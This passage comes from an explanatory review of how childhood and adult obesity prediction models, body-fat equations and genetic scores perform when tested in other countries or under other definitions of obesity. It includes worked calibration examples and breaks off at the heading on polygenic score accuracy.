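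Helforoush and Sayyad (2024), in *Prediction and classification of obesity risk*, merged the original 2,111 records with another 20,758 that have the same columns, and reached 92% accuracy. They write that the larger dataset makes their findings more robust and generalizable. The additional records, which they credit to Reade and Chow, appear to be artificial data for a 2024 Kaggle competition, generated by a model trained on the original file. If so, the merger added nearly ten times as many records but no new people. The evaluation has another weakness. Helforoush and Sayyad removed height so that their model could not calculate BMI, but it could still use weight, which alone had a correlation of 0.92 with the obesity level.

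Besides the Latin American data, Wei and colleagues used 1,610 replies to an online questionnaire in Turkey, from people aged 18 to 54. Their results table shows that the model classified 97.31% of the Turkish test records correctly, but their discussion gives 87.23%. The lower figure may be a copying error, since it is the same as the one for their height-and-weight baseline on the Latin American data. They present the Turkish result as proof that the model generalizes across populations.

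The researchers retrained the model on 60% of the Turkish records and tested it on others from the same survey, so the result shows that their method can learn from a second dataset but doesn't test transfer. With its Latin American parameters, the model might have very different accuracy in Turkey. Still, the Turkish data offer some support for the general idea behind MOFit. They include height but not weight, and a standard random forest classified 85% of the test records correctly. Answers about habits may therefore carry information about body weight, although this task had four classes instead of seven.

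Researchers could also use the Turkish survey for a proper external validation, because it covered nearly everything in the Latin American questionnaire except weight and alcohol. They could train a model on the real Latin American replies without those two inputs, merge the labels into four classes and test the model on the Turkish respondents. There appears to be no published study that does this, or that tests any model from this dataset on people from another country. It is reasonable to expect MOFit and its successors to be less accurate in other regions, but this seems to be untested.

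## A body-fat equation built on British children and tested in other countries

A British equation uses a child's height, weight, age, sex and ethnicity to estimate their body fat in kilograms. Researchers have compared its estimates with physical measurements in 22 other countries, a kind of test that the survey models have not had.

Doctors usually judge children's fatness by BMI, which cannot distinguish fat from lean mass (muscle, bone, organs and water). Two children with the same BMI can have very different amounts of lean mass. *Development and validation of a prediction model for fat mass in children* (Hudda, Fewtrell and colleagues, 2019) adds that dividing weight by height squared does not fully remove the effect of height in children. BMI also overestimates fatness in black children and underestimates it in Asian children. Some countries address this problem in adults by using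 ethnicity-specific BMI thresholds.

Childhood fat mass also seems to be more strongly related to adult type 2 diabetes than weight is. But this evidence comes from Danish childhood records, and *Association of Childhood Fat Mass and Weight With Adult-Onset Type 2 Diabetes* estimated fat mass with the British equation itself.

### Measuring fat with heavy water

To build the equation, researchers first determined children's fat mass using deuterium dilution, which measures how much water the body contains. A fairly constant share of lean tissue is water, and fat contains almost none, so researchers can calculate lean mass from body water and subtract it from weight to get fat mass.

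*Ethnic Variability in Body Size, Proportions and Composition in Children* describes a procedure in which a child gives a saliva sample and then drinks about 0.05 g of heavy water per kilogram of body weight. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. After at least four hours, when the dose has mixed with the water in the body, the child gives a second sample. The more water the body contains, the more diluted the dose is.

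Suppose a child who weighs 30 kg drinks 1,500 mg of heavy water, and the second sample contains 90 mg/kg more of it than the first. The dose has spread through 1,500 / 90 = 16.7 kg of water. This estimate is slightly too high because some deuterium swaps places with hydrogen outside the body water, so researchers divide by 1.044 and get 16.0 kg. If lean tissue is 75% water, the child's lean mass is 16.0 / 0.75 = 21.3 kg, and the other 8.7 kg is fat.

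Hudda and colleagues (2019) put the method's error in measuring body water and lean mass below 1%, but the result depends on the assumed water content of lean tissue. If that were 77% instead of 75%, the same child's estimated fat would be 9.3 kg.

### The British equation

Hudda and colleagues (2019) pooled four British studies with deuterium measurements of 2,375 children aged 4 to 15. Of these children, 37% were white, 25% South Asian and 23% black. The remaining 15% were of other Asian or other, mostly mixed, ethnicity. The equation predicts the natural logarithm of lean mass, with height in metres, weight in kilograms and age in years:

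ln(lean mass) = 0.3073 × height² − 10.0155 / weight + 0.004571 × weight − 0.9180 × ln(age) + 0.6488 × √age + 0.04723 (for boys) + ethnicity term + 2.8055

fat mass = weight − lean mass

The ethnicity term is 0 for white children, 0.01408 for black, −0.06509 for South Asian, −0.02624 for other Asian and −0.01745 for all others. The equation therefore estimates a South Asian child's lean mass to be about 6% lower than that of a white child of the same size, age and sex.

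The equation explained 94.8% of the variance in log lean mass (its R²) among the children used to build it. Like the AUC, R² is unaffected by some kinds of systematic error. For example, it would not change if every estimate of log lean mass were too high by the same amount.

The first external test used 176 children aged 11 and 12 from the Bristol area. The equation explained 90% of the variance in their fat mass but overestimated it by 1.3 kg on average, so its calibration was imperfect even within Britain. The root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 2.6 kg.

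*Quantifying childhood fat mass* (Hudda, Owen and colleagues, 2020) compared the equation with two devices in 174 of the same children. The typical error was 3.4 kg for a dual-energy X-ray scanner and 3.1 kg for bioimpedance, which passes a weak electric current through the body. However, the scanner had the highest R², at 95%. Much of its error came from systematically overestimating fat in the fattest children, so recalibration would probably make it the most accurate of the three. When the researchers replaced the bioimpedance manufacturer's formula with a published one, the device's error fell to 2.3 kg, slightly better than the equation's.

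### The test in 19 countries

For *External validation of a prediction model for estimating fat mass in children* (2022), Hudda, Wells and colleagues looked for studies that had used deuterium dilution on at least 100 healthy children. They found 24, and 14 of the teams agreed to share data. Collaborators contributed four more studies, which brought the total to 5,693 children aged 4 to 15 in 19 countries.

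The researchers applied the British equation unchanged and compared its predictions with the measurements. They calculated the calibration slope and intercept roughly as they would for a risk model, but using log lean mass instead of log odds. The intercept is the average of observed minus predicted log lean mass, so an intercept of 0.05 means true lean mass was about 5% higher than predicted. A typical error of 0.10 on this scale is about 10% of lean mass.

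| Country | Children | R² | Slope | Intercept | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,810 | 93% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mexico | 330 | 93% | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Peru | 56 | 92% | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Brazil | 450 | 77% | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Bangladesh | 187 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Sri Lanka | 288 | 83% | 0.99 | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Russia | 197 | 91% | 0.93 | −0.12 | 0.15 |

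Across all 19 countries, the pooled values were 88.7% for R², 0.98 for the slope and 0.01 for the intercept. Slopes by country ranged only from 0.91 in Spain to 1.05 in Australia and South Africa. The typical error ranged from 1.3 to 4.8 kg and was below 4 kg in 17 countries.

Brazil had the lowest R², probably because of its case mix. Half of the Brazilian children were between 13.1 and 13.6 years old, so there was less variance in lean mass to explain. The typical error there was about the same as in the United States. Russia had a high R² but one of the two largest errors, so R² is a poor guide to where the equation works badly.

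The pooled intercept of 0.01 is misleading too, because overestimates in some countries cancelled underestimates in others. The 95% confidence interval for the intercept excluded zero in all 19 countries. Hudda and colleagues (2022) estimate that the intercept in a new country would probably lie between −0.11 and 0.13. They also report that the equation performed about equally well in richer and poorer countries, with an intercept of 0.00 in the poorer group, but that group includes Russia and Bangladesh, which had the largest errors in opposite directions.

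An error of 10% in lean mass can produce a much larger percentage error in fat. The median Russian child in the study had 25.8 kg of lean mass and 11.3 kg of fat. The equation would overestimate such a child's lean mass by about 3.2 kg and so underestimate their fat by more than a quarter. In Bangladesh, where the median child had 13.6 kg of lean mass and only 2.0 kg of fat, it would underestimate lean mass by about 1.2 kg and estimate fat at 3.2 kg, 60% too high.

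Recalibrating the intercept would reduce the error much more in Russia than in Sri Lanka. The squared typical error is the squared intercept plus the squared scatter that remains after recalibration. In Russia the scatter is √(0.15² − 0.12²), or about 0.09, close to the figure for the United States. In Sri Lanka it is √(0.16² − 0.06²), or about 0.15, so nearly all the error would remain. Noisier measurements or more varied builds among the Sri Lankan children could explain the larger scatter.

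### Recalibration in Kuwait, Lebanon and Morocco

Tunisia was the only one of the 19 countries from the Middle East and North Africa. *External validation of a prediction model for estimating fat mass in Arab children* (Al-Ati, El Kari and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the equation on 471 children from three more countries in the region. It then recalibrated the equation for each country by changing only the constant, 2.8055. The table gives R², slope and intercept for log lean mass, and the typical error for fat mass.

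| | Kuwait | Lebanon | Morocco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 193 | 162 | 116 |
| R², before and after | 91% | 87% | 83% |
| Slope, before and after | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Intercept before | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Intercept after | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Typical error before | 2.2 kg | 1.7 kg | 2.9 kg |
| Typical error after | 1.3 kg | 1.6 kg | 2.8 kg |

Recalibration helped most in Kuwait because the intercept error was largest there. In Lebanon, where the researchers also had bioimpedance readings, the equation was more accurate than the device (2.4 kg) even before recalibration.

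The Kuwaiti figures can be used to follow the correction from start to finish.

1. **Predict.** The researchers put each child's details into the British equation. For example, an 8-year-old girl who is 1.30 m tall, weighs 33 kg and has the ethnicity code "other" gets a predicted log lean mass of 3.081. This corresponds to 21.8 kg of lean mass and 11.2 kg of fat.
2. **Fit observed on predicted values.** Across the 193 children, the line that best relates measured to predicted log lean mass has a slope of 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.05. This is compatible with 1, so the slope needs no correction.
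3. **Read off the intercept.** With the slope held at 1, the intercept is −0.083. Adding it to the British constant gives the Kuwaiti constant, 2.8055 − 0.083 = 2.723.
4. **Correct the estimate.** The girl's log lean mass becomes 3.081 − 0.083 = 2.998, or 20.0 kg of lean mass. Her estimated fat rises from 11.2 to 13.0 kg, or from 34% to 39% of her weight.

In Lebanon the confidence interval for the slope was 0.86 to 0.97, entirely below 1, so a fuller recalibration would also multiply the predicted log lean mass by 0.91 and re-estimate the intercept to match. Without this slope correction, a Lebanese child with a predicted lean mass 22% above average would still get an estimate about 2% too high. The researchers may not have adjusted the slope because this error is small.

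The intercepts are zero after recalibration because the researchers chose each constant to make them zero in the same children, so they are not evidence that the new equations work. How well the Kuwaiti constant fits other Kuwaiti children depends on how representative those 193 were. The same applies to the 19 constants from the 2022 study.

### Borrowing Russia's correction for Kazakhstan

*Childhood Body Fat Patterns and Obesity Prevalence in Kazakhstan* (Abdrakhmanova, Aringazina and colleagues, 2024) estimated body fat in a country with no deuterium measurements of its own, using heights and weights from surveys of several thousand children aged 8 and 9. It used the equation with the constant for Russia, 2.6897, and justified this by the two countries' location and the similarities between their populations. The estimates were very high. In 2020, estimated fat averaged 33% of body weight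 for 8-year-old boys and 35% for girls.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of constant. Kazakhstan also borders China, which has its own constant from the 2022 study. The average 8-year-old boy in the 2020 survey was 1.30 m tall and weighed 28.2 kg. For a boy of exactly that age and size, with the ethnicity code "other Asian" that Abdrakhmanova and colleagues used, the equation gives very different results:

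| Constant | Lean mass | Fat mass | Fat as share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2.6897 | 18.7 kg | 9.5 kg | 34% |
| United Kingdom, 2.8055 | 21.0 kg | 7.2 kg | 25% |
| China, 2.8867 | 22.8 kg | 5.4 kg | 19% |

The Chinese constant comes from only 95 children and is not necessarily a better choice. But the boy's height and weight are the same in all three rows, so the finding that Kazakh children are unusually fat depends largely on a constant estimated from 197 Russian children.

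Using one country's constant in another assumes that children of the same height, weight, age, sex and ethnicity code have the same lean mass on average in both countries. It also assumes that the constant reflects how children in the first country are built, rather than who took part in the study or how the laboratory worked. The constants published by Hudda and colleagues (2022) and Al-Ati and colleagues can be used to check how often countries in the same region have similar constants.

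| Pair of countries | Constants | Difference in estimated lean mass |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco and Tunisia | 2.786 and 2.786 | 0.1% |
| South Africa and Namibia | 2.758 and 2.750 | 0.8% |
| Brazil and Peru | 2.854 and 2.845 | 0.9% |
| Lebanon and Kuwait | 2.828 and 2.723 | 11% |
| Bangladesh and Sri Lanka | 2.901 and 2.748 | 17% |
| Poland and Russia | 2.845 and 2.690 | 17% |

Borrowing the constant would have worked well in the first three pairs and badly in the others. Russia's constant is the lowest, so using it in another country is particularly risky.

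Some local evidence also contradicts the Kazakh estimates. Abdrakhmanova and colleagues cite a study of 160 children aged 9 and 10 from the Almaty region, in which fat made up 18% of weight in boys of normal BMI and 32% in obese boys. If those figures are right, boys cannot average 33%, because most are not obese. Abdrakhmanova and colleagues consider the two studies not comparable because fat varies among children with the same BMI. Such variation between individuals would not explain so large a gap between averages, but a difference in how the two studies assessed fat might.

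Comparisons over time within Kazakhstan are more reliable, because a wrong constant shifts the estimates for every year in the same direction. The rise in body fat among 9-year-old boys between 2015 and 2020 would probably still appear with a different constant. The share of children above a fixed cut-off is less reliable. Abdrakhmanova and colleagues estimated that 20% of 8-year-old boys in 2020 were above an American threshold for excess fat, and the British constant would make that share much lower.

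A local correction would need few measurements. If the scatter in log lean mass is about 0.10, as in many of the countries tested, deuterium measurements of 100 representative Kazakh children would estimate the constant to within about 2% (1.96 × 0.10 / √100 ≈ 0.02).

### Why the equation may travel better than a questionnaire

The British equation probably transfers better than a model based on answers about lifestyle, such as MOFit, although no study has compared the two kinds of model abroad. Height and weight are measured in the same units everywhere, but the same survey answer about food or transport may mean different things in different countries. Height and weight are also physically related to body fat, because weight is the sum of fat and lean mass and taller children generally have more lean tissue. The training data probably helped too, since the children were measured and came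 from several ethnic groups.

Part of the equation's success abroad comes from the children's wide range of ages and sizes, though. Older and larger children have more lean mass everywhere, so almost any sensible formula based on age and size would have a high R² in a group aged 4 to 15. A harder test would be to predict fat as a percentage of weight among children of the same age and BMI, where size alone helps little.

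The ethnicity term also transfers less well to other countries than height and weight do. In the British data, "other" mostly meant children of mixed ethnicity, but in the later tests it covered all the Mexican, Brazilian, Russian and Kuwaiti children. These groups shared one code but needed corrections ranging from +5% of lean mass in Mexico to −11% in Russia.

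## Obesity risk models tested in other countries and under other definitions of obesity

The British body-fat equation estimates how much fat a child has now. Other models predict, sometimes from birth, whether a child will become obese. Researchers have tested a few of these models in other countries, and the results depend partly on how each country defines obesity.

### A Finnish model in Italy and Massachusetts

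Morandi, Meyre and colleagues (2012), in *Estimation of Newborn Risk for Child or Adolescent Obesity*, used data on 4,032 children from northern Finland to build a logistic regression that predicts at birth whether a child will be obese at age 7. At that age, 121 of the children (3%) were obese. The model has six predictors: the father's BMI, the mother's BMI, the number of people in the household, birth weight, the mother's occupation and whether she smoked during pregnancy. The parents' BMIs alone gave an AUC of 0.74, and adding the other four predictors raised it to 0.78. Each extra unit of the father's BMI multiplies the child's odds of obesity by 1.19, so a child whose father has a BMI of 30 has about 2.8 times the odds of a child whose father has a BMI of 24.

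The researchers then tested the model on 1,503 children aged 4 to 12 from the Veneto region of Italy and 1,032 seven-year-olds from Massachusetts. The Italian records lacked household size and smoking, so the researchers left both out of the equation they used for Italy.

| | Finland | Italy | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of children who were obese | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| AUC, full Finnish equation | 0.78 | not tested | 0.73 |
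| AUC, reduced Finnish equation | 0.73 | 0.70 | not reported |
| Calibration test, p-value | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| AUC, equation refitted locally | – | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The p-values come from the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which groups children by predicted risk and compares the predicted and actual number of obese children in each group. A low p-value means the differences are larger than chance would easily produce. The predictions were off in Massachusetts, but the test does not show by how much or in which direction. The Italian result is weak evidence of good calibration because, with only about 60 obese children, the test could easily have missed an error.

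The model also had some help. Before each test, Morandi and colleagues replaced the Finnish intercept with one based on the local obesity rate and the local averages of the predictors. They do not give the formula, but the simplest one assigns the local obesity rate π to a child with average predictors:

α = ln(π / (1 − π)) − (β₁x̄₁ + β₂x̄₂ + … + βₖx̄ₖ)

If they used this formula, it may have caused some of the error in Massachusetts. When a condition is rare, children with above-average log odds raise the mean risk by more than children with below-average log odds lower it. With an obesity rate of 8% and the spread of predictions typical of an AUC of 0.73, the average predicted risk would be about 10%.

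Morandi and colleagues have a different explanation, that the mother's occupation and household size are related to obesity differently in different societies. When they refitted the model in Massachusetts, both predictors dropped out. The new equation kept the parents' BMIs and smoking during pregnancy, and added race and the mother's weight gain during pregnancy. The Finnish equation could not have included race because nearly everyone in the Finnish cohort had the same ethnic background, which left too little variation to estimate its effect. In Italy only the parents' BMIs and the child's gender remained. Parental BMI had a similar effect in all three places.

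In Massachusetts, the refitted equation had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the Finnish equation. Both figures come from the same children, so case mix cannot explain the gap. Some of it is probably overfitting, since the refitted equation was tested on the same data used to fit it, which included only about 80 obese children. The rest would come from differences in the equations' predictors and weights. Morandi and colleagues recommend local equations wherever possible.

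A model does not always need new coefficients when the obesity rate changes. *Stability of the Associations between Early Life Risk Indicators and Adolescent Overweight* compares Finnish children born in 1966 with others born about 20 years later. The share who were overweight at age 15 rose from 9% to 16%, but the mother's BMI and the child's early weight had similar associations with later overweight in both groups. In that situation, updating only the model's intercept might be enough.

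### The SLOPE models in Bradford

In *Childhood overweight and obesity at the start of primary school* (2022), Ziauddeen, Roderick and colleagues tested a set of English models called SLOPE. The models come from records of 30,958 children in and around Southampton. They predict whether a child will be overweight or obese at age 4 or 5, defined as a BMI at or above the 91st centile of British growth charts. One model is for use at the mother's first antenatal appointment, one is for use at birth, and two add the child's weight at about 1 or 2 years.

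The test used 8,003 children from Bradford, in northern England, and 60% of their mothers were Asian. The table shows how well the models ranked children in each place, and what would happen in Bradford if doctors flagged every child with a predicted risk of at least 20%. The last column can be calculated from the other figures and the share of Bradford children who became overweight or obese, which was 14.5%.

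| Stage | AUC, Southampton | AUC, Bradford | Children flagged | Cases caught | Flagged children who became overweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appointment | 0.66 | 0.64 | 36.9% | 53.3% | 21% |
| Birth | 0.69 | 0.65 | 23.0% | 38.7% | 24% |
| About 1 year | 0.78 | 0.75 | 22.7% | 52.0% | 33% |
| About 2 years | 0.83 | 0.82 | 21.2% | 59.6% | 41% |

The models ranked children by risk about as well in Bradford as in the population they were trained on, although the first model ranks them poorly in both. Out of 1,000 Bradford pregnancies, the first model would flag 369. These would include 77 of the 145 children who later became overweight, compared with about 54 if doctors picked 369 pregnancies at random. The other 292 would be false alarms. The models are much more useful by age 2, but that leaves less time for prevention.

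The two earliest models also overestimated risk among the children they ranked highest. At the first appointment, about 800 children had a predicted risk of 30% or more, but the published figures imply that only 28% of them became overweight. Such overestimates make a fixed threshold flag more families than intended. Ziauddeen and colleagues conclude that 20% is the best threshold because 25% and 30% caught fewer cases. But a higher threshold can never catch more cases, so the choice should depend on how the burden of unnecessary support compares with the harm of missing a child who will become overweight.

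The results for the later stages are less certain than the large sample suggests, because the child's weight was missing for 54% of the sample at age 1 and 41% at age 2. The researchers estimated the missing values from other information. Even so, SLOPE is one of two British models that have reached pilot testing in clinics, according to *Consumer Health Informatics to Advance Precision Prevention*.

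BMI may also be a less suitable outcome in Bradford because it underestimates body fat in South Asian children. By the 91st-centile definition, 13.7% of children with Asian mothers were overweight, compared with 15.5% of those with white mothers. But a model could predict South Asian children's BMI perfectly and still miss some who have too much fat.

### The same children under Chinese and international standards

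Researchers have not agreed on one definition of childhood obesity. In *Predicting childhood overweight and obesity using maternal and early life risk factors* (2017), Ziauddeen, Roderick and colleagues reviewed eight models and found four different sets of BMI criteria among them.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and application of machine learning models for obesity*, applied two definitions of obesity to the same survey of 22,555 people aged 3 to 18 in a district of Beijing. Under the World Health Organization (WHO) standard, they counted children as obese if their BMI was more than two standard deviations above the average of a reference group of the same age and sex. The Chinese standard, from December 2024, uses Chinese reference data. It seems to set fixed BMI cut-offs by sex for each age from 7 to 18, but the paper describes the standard's rules inconsistently.

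The researchers built a separate model for each standard and tested both on a survey of 5,343 children in Tangshan, a city in the neighbouring province of Hebei.

| | Chinese standard | WHO standard |
|---|---|---|
| Obese boys in Beijing | 2,542 | 2,596 |
| Obese girls in Beijing | 1,673 | 1,191 |
| Predictors in the model | 5 | 12 |
| AUC in Beijing | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| AUC in Tangshan | 0.699 | 0.707 |

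Switching from the Chinese to the WHO standard hardly changes the number of boys classified as obese but reduces the number of girls by 29%. A model well calibrated for girls under the Chinese standard would therefore overestimate their risk under the WHO standard.

Neither model includes sex as a predictor. In the data for the WHO model, 28% of boys and 13% of girls were obese. Unless other predictors, such as birth weight, account for this difference, the model's predictions must be too low for boys and too high for girls. Zheng and colleagues report subgroup tests by age but not by sex.

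The two models differ in their predictors and type of algorithm, so their nearly equal AUCs do not show that the choice of standard is unimportant. Training a model under one standard and testing it under the other would be more informative, but Zheng and colleagues did not do this.

They also left overweight children out of the Beijing data, 3,619 of them under the Chinese standard. Removing the children just below the obesity cut-off makes obese children easier to distinguish from the rest, and raises the share who are obese from 19% to 22%. The researchers have put both models online for parents and doctors, some of whom will enter the details of an overweight child. They acknowledge that the scores may be ambiguous for such children. The models also estimate whether a child is obese now, which a parent could find out more reliably by measuring the child's height and weight.

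### BMI thresholds for different ethnic groups

Definitions of adult obesity also vary, as the Chinese and Indian cut-offs showed. One argument for lower cut-offs in Asian populations is that people in these populations tend to have more body fat at the same BMI.

Caleyachetty and colleagues (2021) followed about 1.5 million adults in England to find the BMI at which each ethnic group had the same risk of developing type 2 diabetes as white people with a BMI of 30, after adjusting for age and sex. That BMI was 23.9 for South Asian people, 26.6 for Arab people, 26.9 for Chinese people and 28.1 for black people. If a threshold is meant to identify people with a certain risk of diabetes, a single cut-off of 30 misses many people in these groups.

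BMI cut-offs for different populations are hard to choose. The English figures are for diabetes, and another disease could give different ones. "Asian" also covers very different populations. A WHO expert group reviewed the evidence in 2004 and found that the BMI at which health risks became noticeable ranged from 22 to 25 among Asian populations, and the BMI for high risk from 26 to 31. It therefore kept the international cut-offs and added 23 and 27.5 as points at which health services might act.

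### A Korean model with a higher AUC in the United States

Shangguan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used two different definitions of obesity to train and test a model that identifies people who have both obesity and depression. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, they built the model from a Korean health survey of 3,357 physically inactive adults. They counted people as obese if they had a BMI of at least 25 or a large waist (90 cm for men, 85 cm for women), and as depressed if they scored at least 10 out of 27 on a standard questionnaire. The model uses 24 predictors, and blood insulin level is the most influential.

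The AUC was 0.783 for Koreans surveyed in 2011 and 0.744 for those surveyed in 2012. It was 0.886 for 2,070 physically inactive adults from a US survey. For the US test, Shangguan and colleagues switched to American criteria for obesity, which usually means a BMI of at least 30. They describe the result as exceptional generalizability.

A stricter definition of obesity can raise the AUC without any improvement in the model. Suppose a blood test is positive for 10% of people with a BMI below 25, 20% of those between 25 and 30, and 80% of those above 30, and that there are 100 people in each group. If obesity starts at 25, the test is positive for 50% of obese people and negative for 90% of the others, so its AUC is 0.70. If obesity starts at 30, the figures are 80% and 85%, and the AUC is about 0.83. The test results are the same in both cases, but the higher cut-off classes the middle group,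 whose results resemble those of lean people, as not obese.

The Americans may also have varied more in weight and insulin than the Koreans, which would make them easier to rank. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the confidence interval for the 2011 figure runs from 0.70 to 0.86.

The US result suggests that the model can rank Americans by their chance of having both depression and obesity under the US definition. It does not show that the predictors have the same relation to the outcome in both countries. Researchers could learn more by applying each country's definition to both surveys, which would give four AUCs instead of two. They could also train a new model on part of the US data and test it on the rest. If the new model had an AUC of 0.95, the Korean model's 0.886 would suggest that training on Korean rather than US data had reduced its performance in the US.

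The researchers also did not recalibrate the model for the United States, and its probabilities were already too high in Korea. They had used SMOTE to raise the share of positive cases in the training data to one in six. Based on the published percentages, 26 of the 713 people in a Korean test set had both conditions. The model gave 201 people a risk of 10% or more, but only 17 of them (8.5%) had both conditions. Shangguan and colleagues accept that the model produces too many false alarms to be used as a screening test by itself.

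### A model of US children's health records

Differences in definition matter less within one country. In *Reliable prediction of childhood obesity using only routinely collected EHRs is possible*, Gupta, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a neural network from the medical records of 36,191 children at Nemours, a US chain of children's clinics. The model uses a child's diagnoses, medications and measurements in chronological order to predict obesity up to three years ahead. The same American growth charts defined obesity for all the children.

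In *An Interoperable Machine Learning Pipeline for Pediatric Obesity Risk Estimation*, Fayyaz, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested the network in three ways. They first split the data at random into training and test sets. They then trained the network on children born up to 2009 and tested it on those born later. Finally, they trained it on data from clinics in the Delaware Valley, in the northeastern United States, and tested it on 3,343 children in Florida. They report AUCs for all ages, some of which are below.

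| Records used | Age at prediction | Random split | Later births | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth to 2 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Birth to 2 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Birth to 4 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Birth to 7 | 8 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Birth to 7 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Across all 18 combinations of ages, the AUC was 0.02 to 0.05 lower in Florida than in the random split, and at most 0.02 lower for later births. Accuracy therefore fell more in another region than in a later period, but both drops were small. Florida was a fairly easy test, since the clinics belong to the same organisation and probably record data in similar ways. A child's earlier weight also helps predict obesity in any region. The last weight measurement before age 2, used alone, predicted obesity at age 5 with an AUC of 0.71.

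For predictions at age 5, Gupta and colleagues found that the AUC varied by 0.04 across racial groups, 0.01 between Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, 0.008 between public and private insurance, and 0.001 between the sexes. They take this as a sign of fairness, although similar AUCs do not guarantee good calibration in each group. The subgroup test also used the random split, so it does not show whether the model predicted equally well for each group in Florida.

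Selection is another concern. The researchers excluded 44% of the initial 68,029 children for having too few check-ups with recorded height and weight. Children who rarely see a doctor are therefore scarce in both the training and test data, and the model's accuracy for them is unknown.

### Separating case mix from a changed relation

A model may do worse in a new place because the case mix is different or because the predictors relate to the outcome differently there. Only the second problem requires new weights or a new intercept, so researchers need to tell the two apart.

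*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2014) describes a framework that starts by measuring how similar the people used to test a model are to those used to develop it. If the two groups are very similar, the test shows only that the model's results are reproducible. Testing transportability, meaning whether the model works for a different kind of population, requires people who differ from the original group.

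A dataset-membership model is one way to measure similarity, and the researchers in the Thai dengue test also used one. The earlier example of two age groups shows how it works. In the home sample, 80% of people are under 40, compared with 20% in the new population. At home, 10% of the younger group and 40% of the older group are obese.

1. **Pool the data.** Take 1,000 people from each place and label each person "home" or "new".
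2. **Predict the label.** Fit a model that guesses the label from the predictors, in this case age group. Of the 1,000 younger people in the pool, 800 are from home, so a younger person has an 80% chance of being from home. An older person has a 20% chance.
3. **Measure the difference.** The AUC of these guesses is 0.80, so the two case mixes are very different.
4. **Add the outcome.** Fit the model again with obesity as an extra predictor. If the relation between age and obesity is the same in both places, obesity gives no further clue to where a person comes from.

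If only 25% of older people in the new population are obese, instead of 40%, the pool contains 80 obese older people from home and 200 from the new population. An obese older person then has a 29% chance of being from home, compared with 17% for an older person who is not obese. Obesity now helps identify a person's dataset, which shows that the relation has changed.

The same probabilities can show how much each change contributes to a loss of AUC. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose a method for this in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*. In a simple version, the analyst gives each person in the new population a weight of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability, based on the predictors alone, that the person comes from the home sample. Younger people get a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and older people 0.2 /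 0.8 = 0.25. The weighted population has the same age mix as the home sample, and the analyst recalculates the AUC on it.

| | Only the case mix differs | The relation differs too |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity among older people in the new population | 40% | 25% |
| AUC at home | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| AUC in the new population | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| AUC in the new population, weighted | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Weighting recovers the whole loss in the first case. In the second, it recovers 0.04 of the 0.11 lost, and the remaining 0.07 comes from the changed relation.

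Calibration can help researchers separate the two explanations when they cannot pool the data. Turchin, Shubina and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive models of adverse outcomes of overweight or obesity*, tested 12 models from a Massachusetts health system on 437,223 overweight or obese adults from across the United States. Eleven of the models ranked patients reasonably well, but deaths over five years were nearly 80% more frequent than the model for death predicted. The national patients were older and heavier, which would raise the death rate, but the model already accounts for predictors such as BMI, so case mix is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Turchin and colleagues point out that Massachusetts has one of the lowest death rates in the country. People there may live longer than others with the same recorded predictors.

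These methods can only account for predictors that the datasets contain. If diets differ between countries and neither survey records diet, the effect will look like a change in how the predictors relate to obesity. A different definition of obesity will look like such a change too. Weighting also becomes unreliable when some groups are very rare in the new data, because a few people then get very large weights.

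None of the obesity studies above reports a dataset-membership test. The Korean model would be a good candidate for one because researchers can download both the Korean and US surveys, but they would first have to apply the same definition of obesity to both.

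## Genetic scores for body weight built mostly on people of European ancestry

The Finnish birth model predicted a child's obesity partly from the parents' BMIs. A genetic score uses only DNA, which is also available at birth. The genetic score with the most training data is far less accurate for rural Ugandans than for Britons, even though laboratories can read DNA the same way in any country and it stays the same when a family moves or changes its diet.

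### How a polygenic score works

Human DNA varies from person to person at millions of places, called variants. People inherit one copy of their DNA from each parent, so they have 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given version of a variant. A polygenic score is a weighted sum of these counts:

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_M g_M

Here g₁ is the number of copies of the first variant the person has, β₁ is the estimated effect of one copy on BMI, and M is the number of variants. For example, if three variants have estimated effects of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02, a person with 1, 2 and 0 copies has a score of 0.09 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.19 BMI units.

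Real scores use many more variants because each has little effect. Lauer, Stalter and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusion of a multi-ancestry polygenic risk score*, put the known effects of individual variants at 0.01 to 0.09 BMI units. Lankester, Guarischi-Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Body mass index and breastfeeding behavior among women participants*, applied an older score with 2.1 million variants to US veterans.

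Researchers get the weight given to each variant in a score from a genome-wide association study, which tests variants one at a time for an association with BMI in a large group of people. They usually judge the score by its R², the share of variation in BMI that it explains beyond age, sex and broad ancestry. This measure needs no obesity cut-off, so differing definitions of obesity don't affect it.

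### Why the weights lose accuracy in another population

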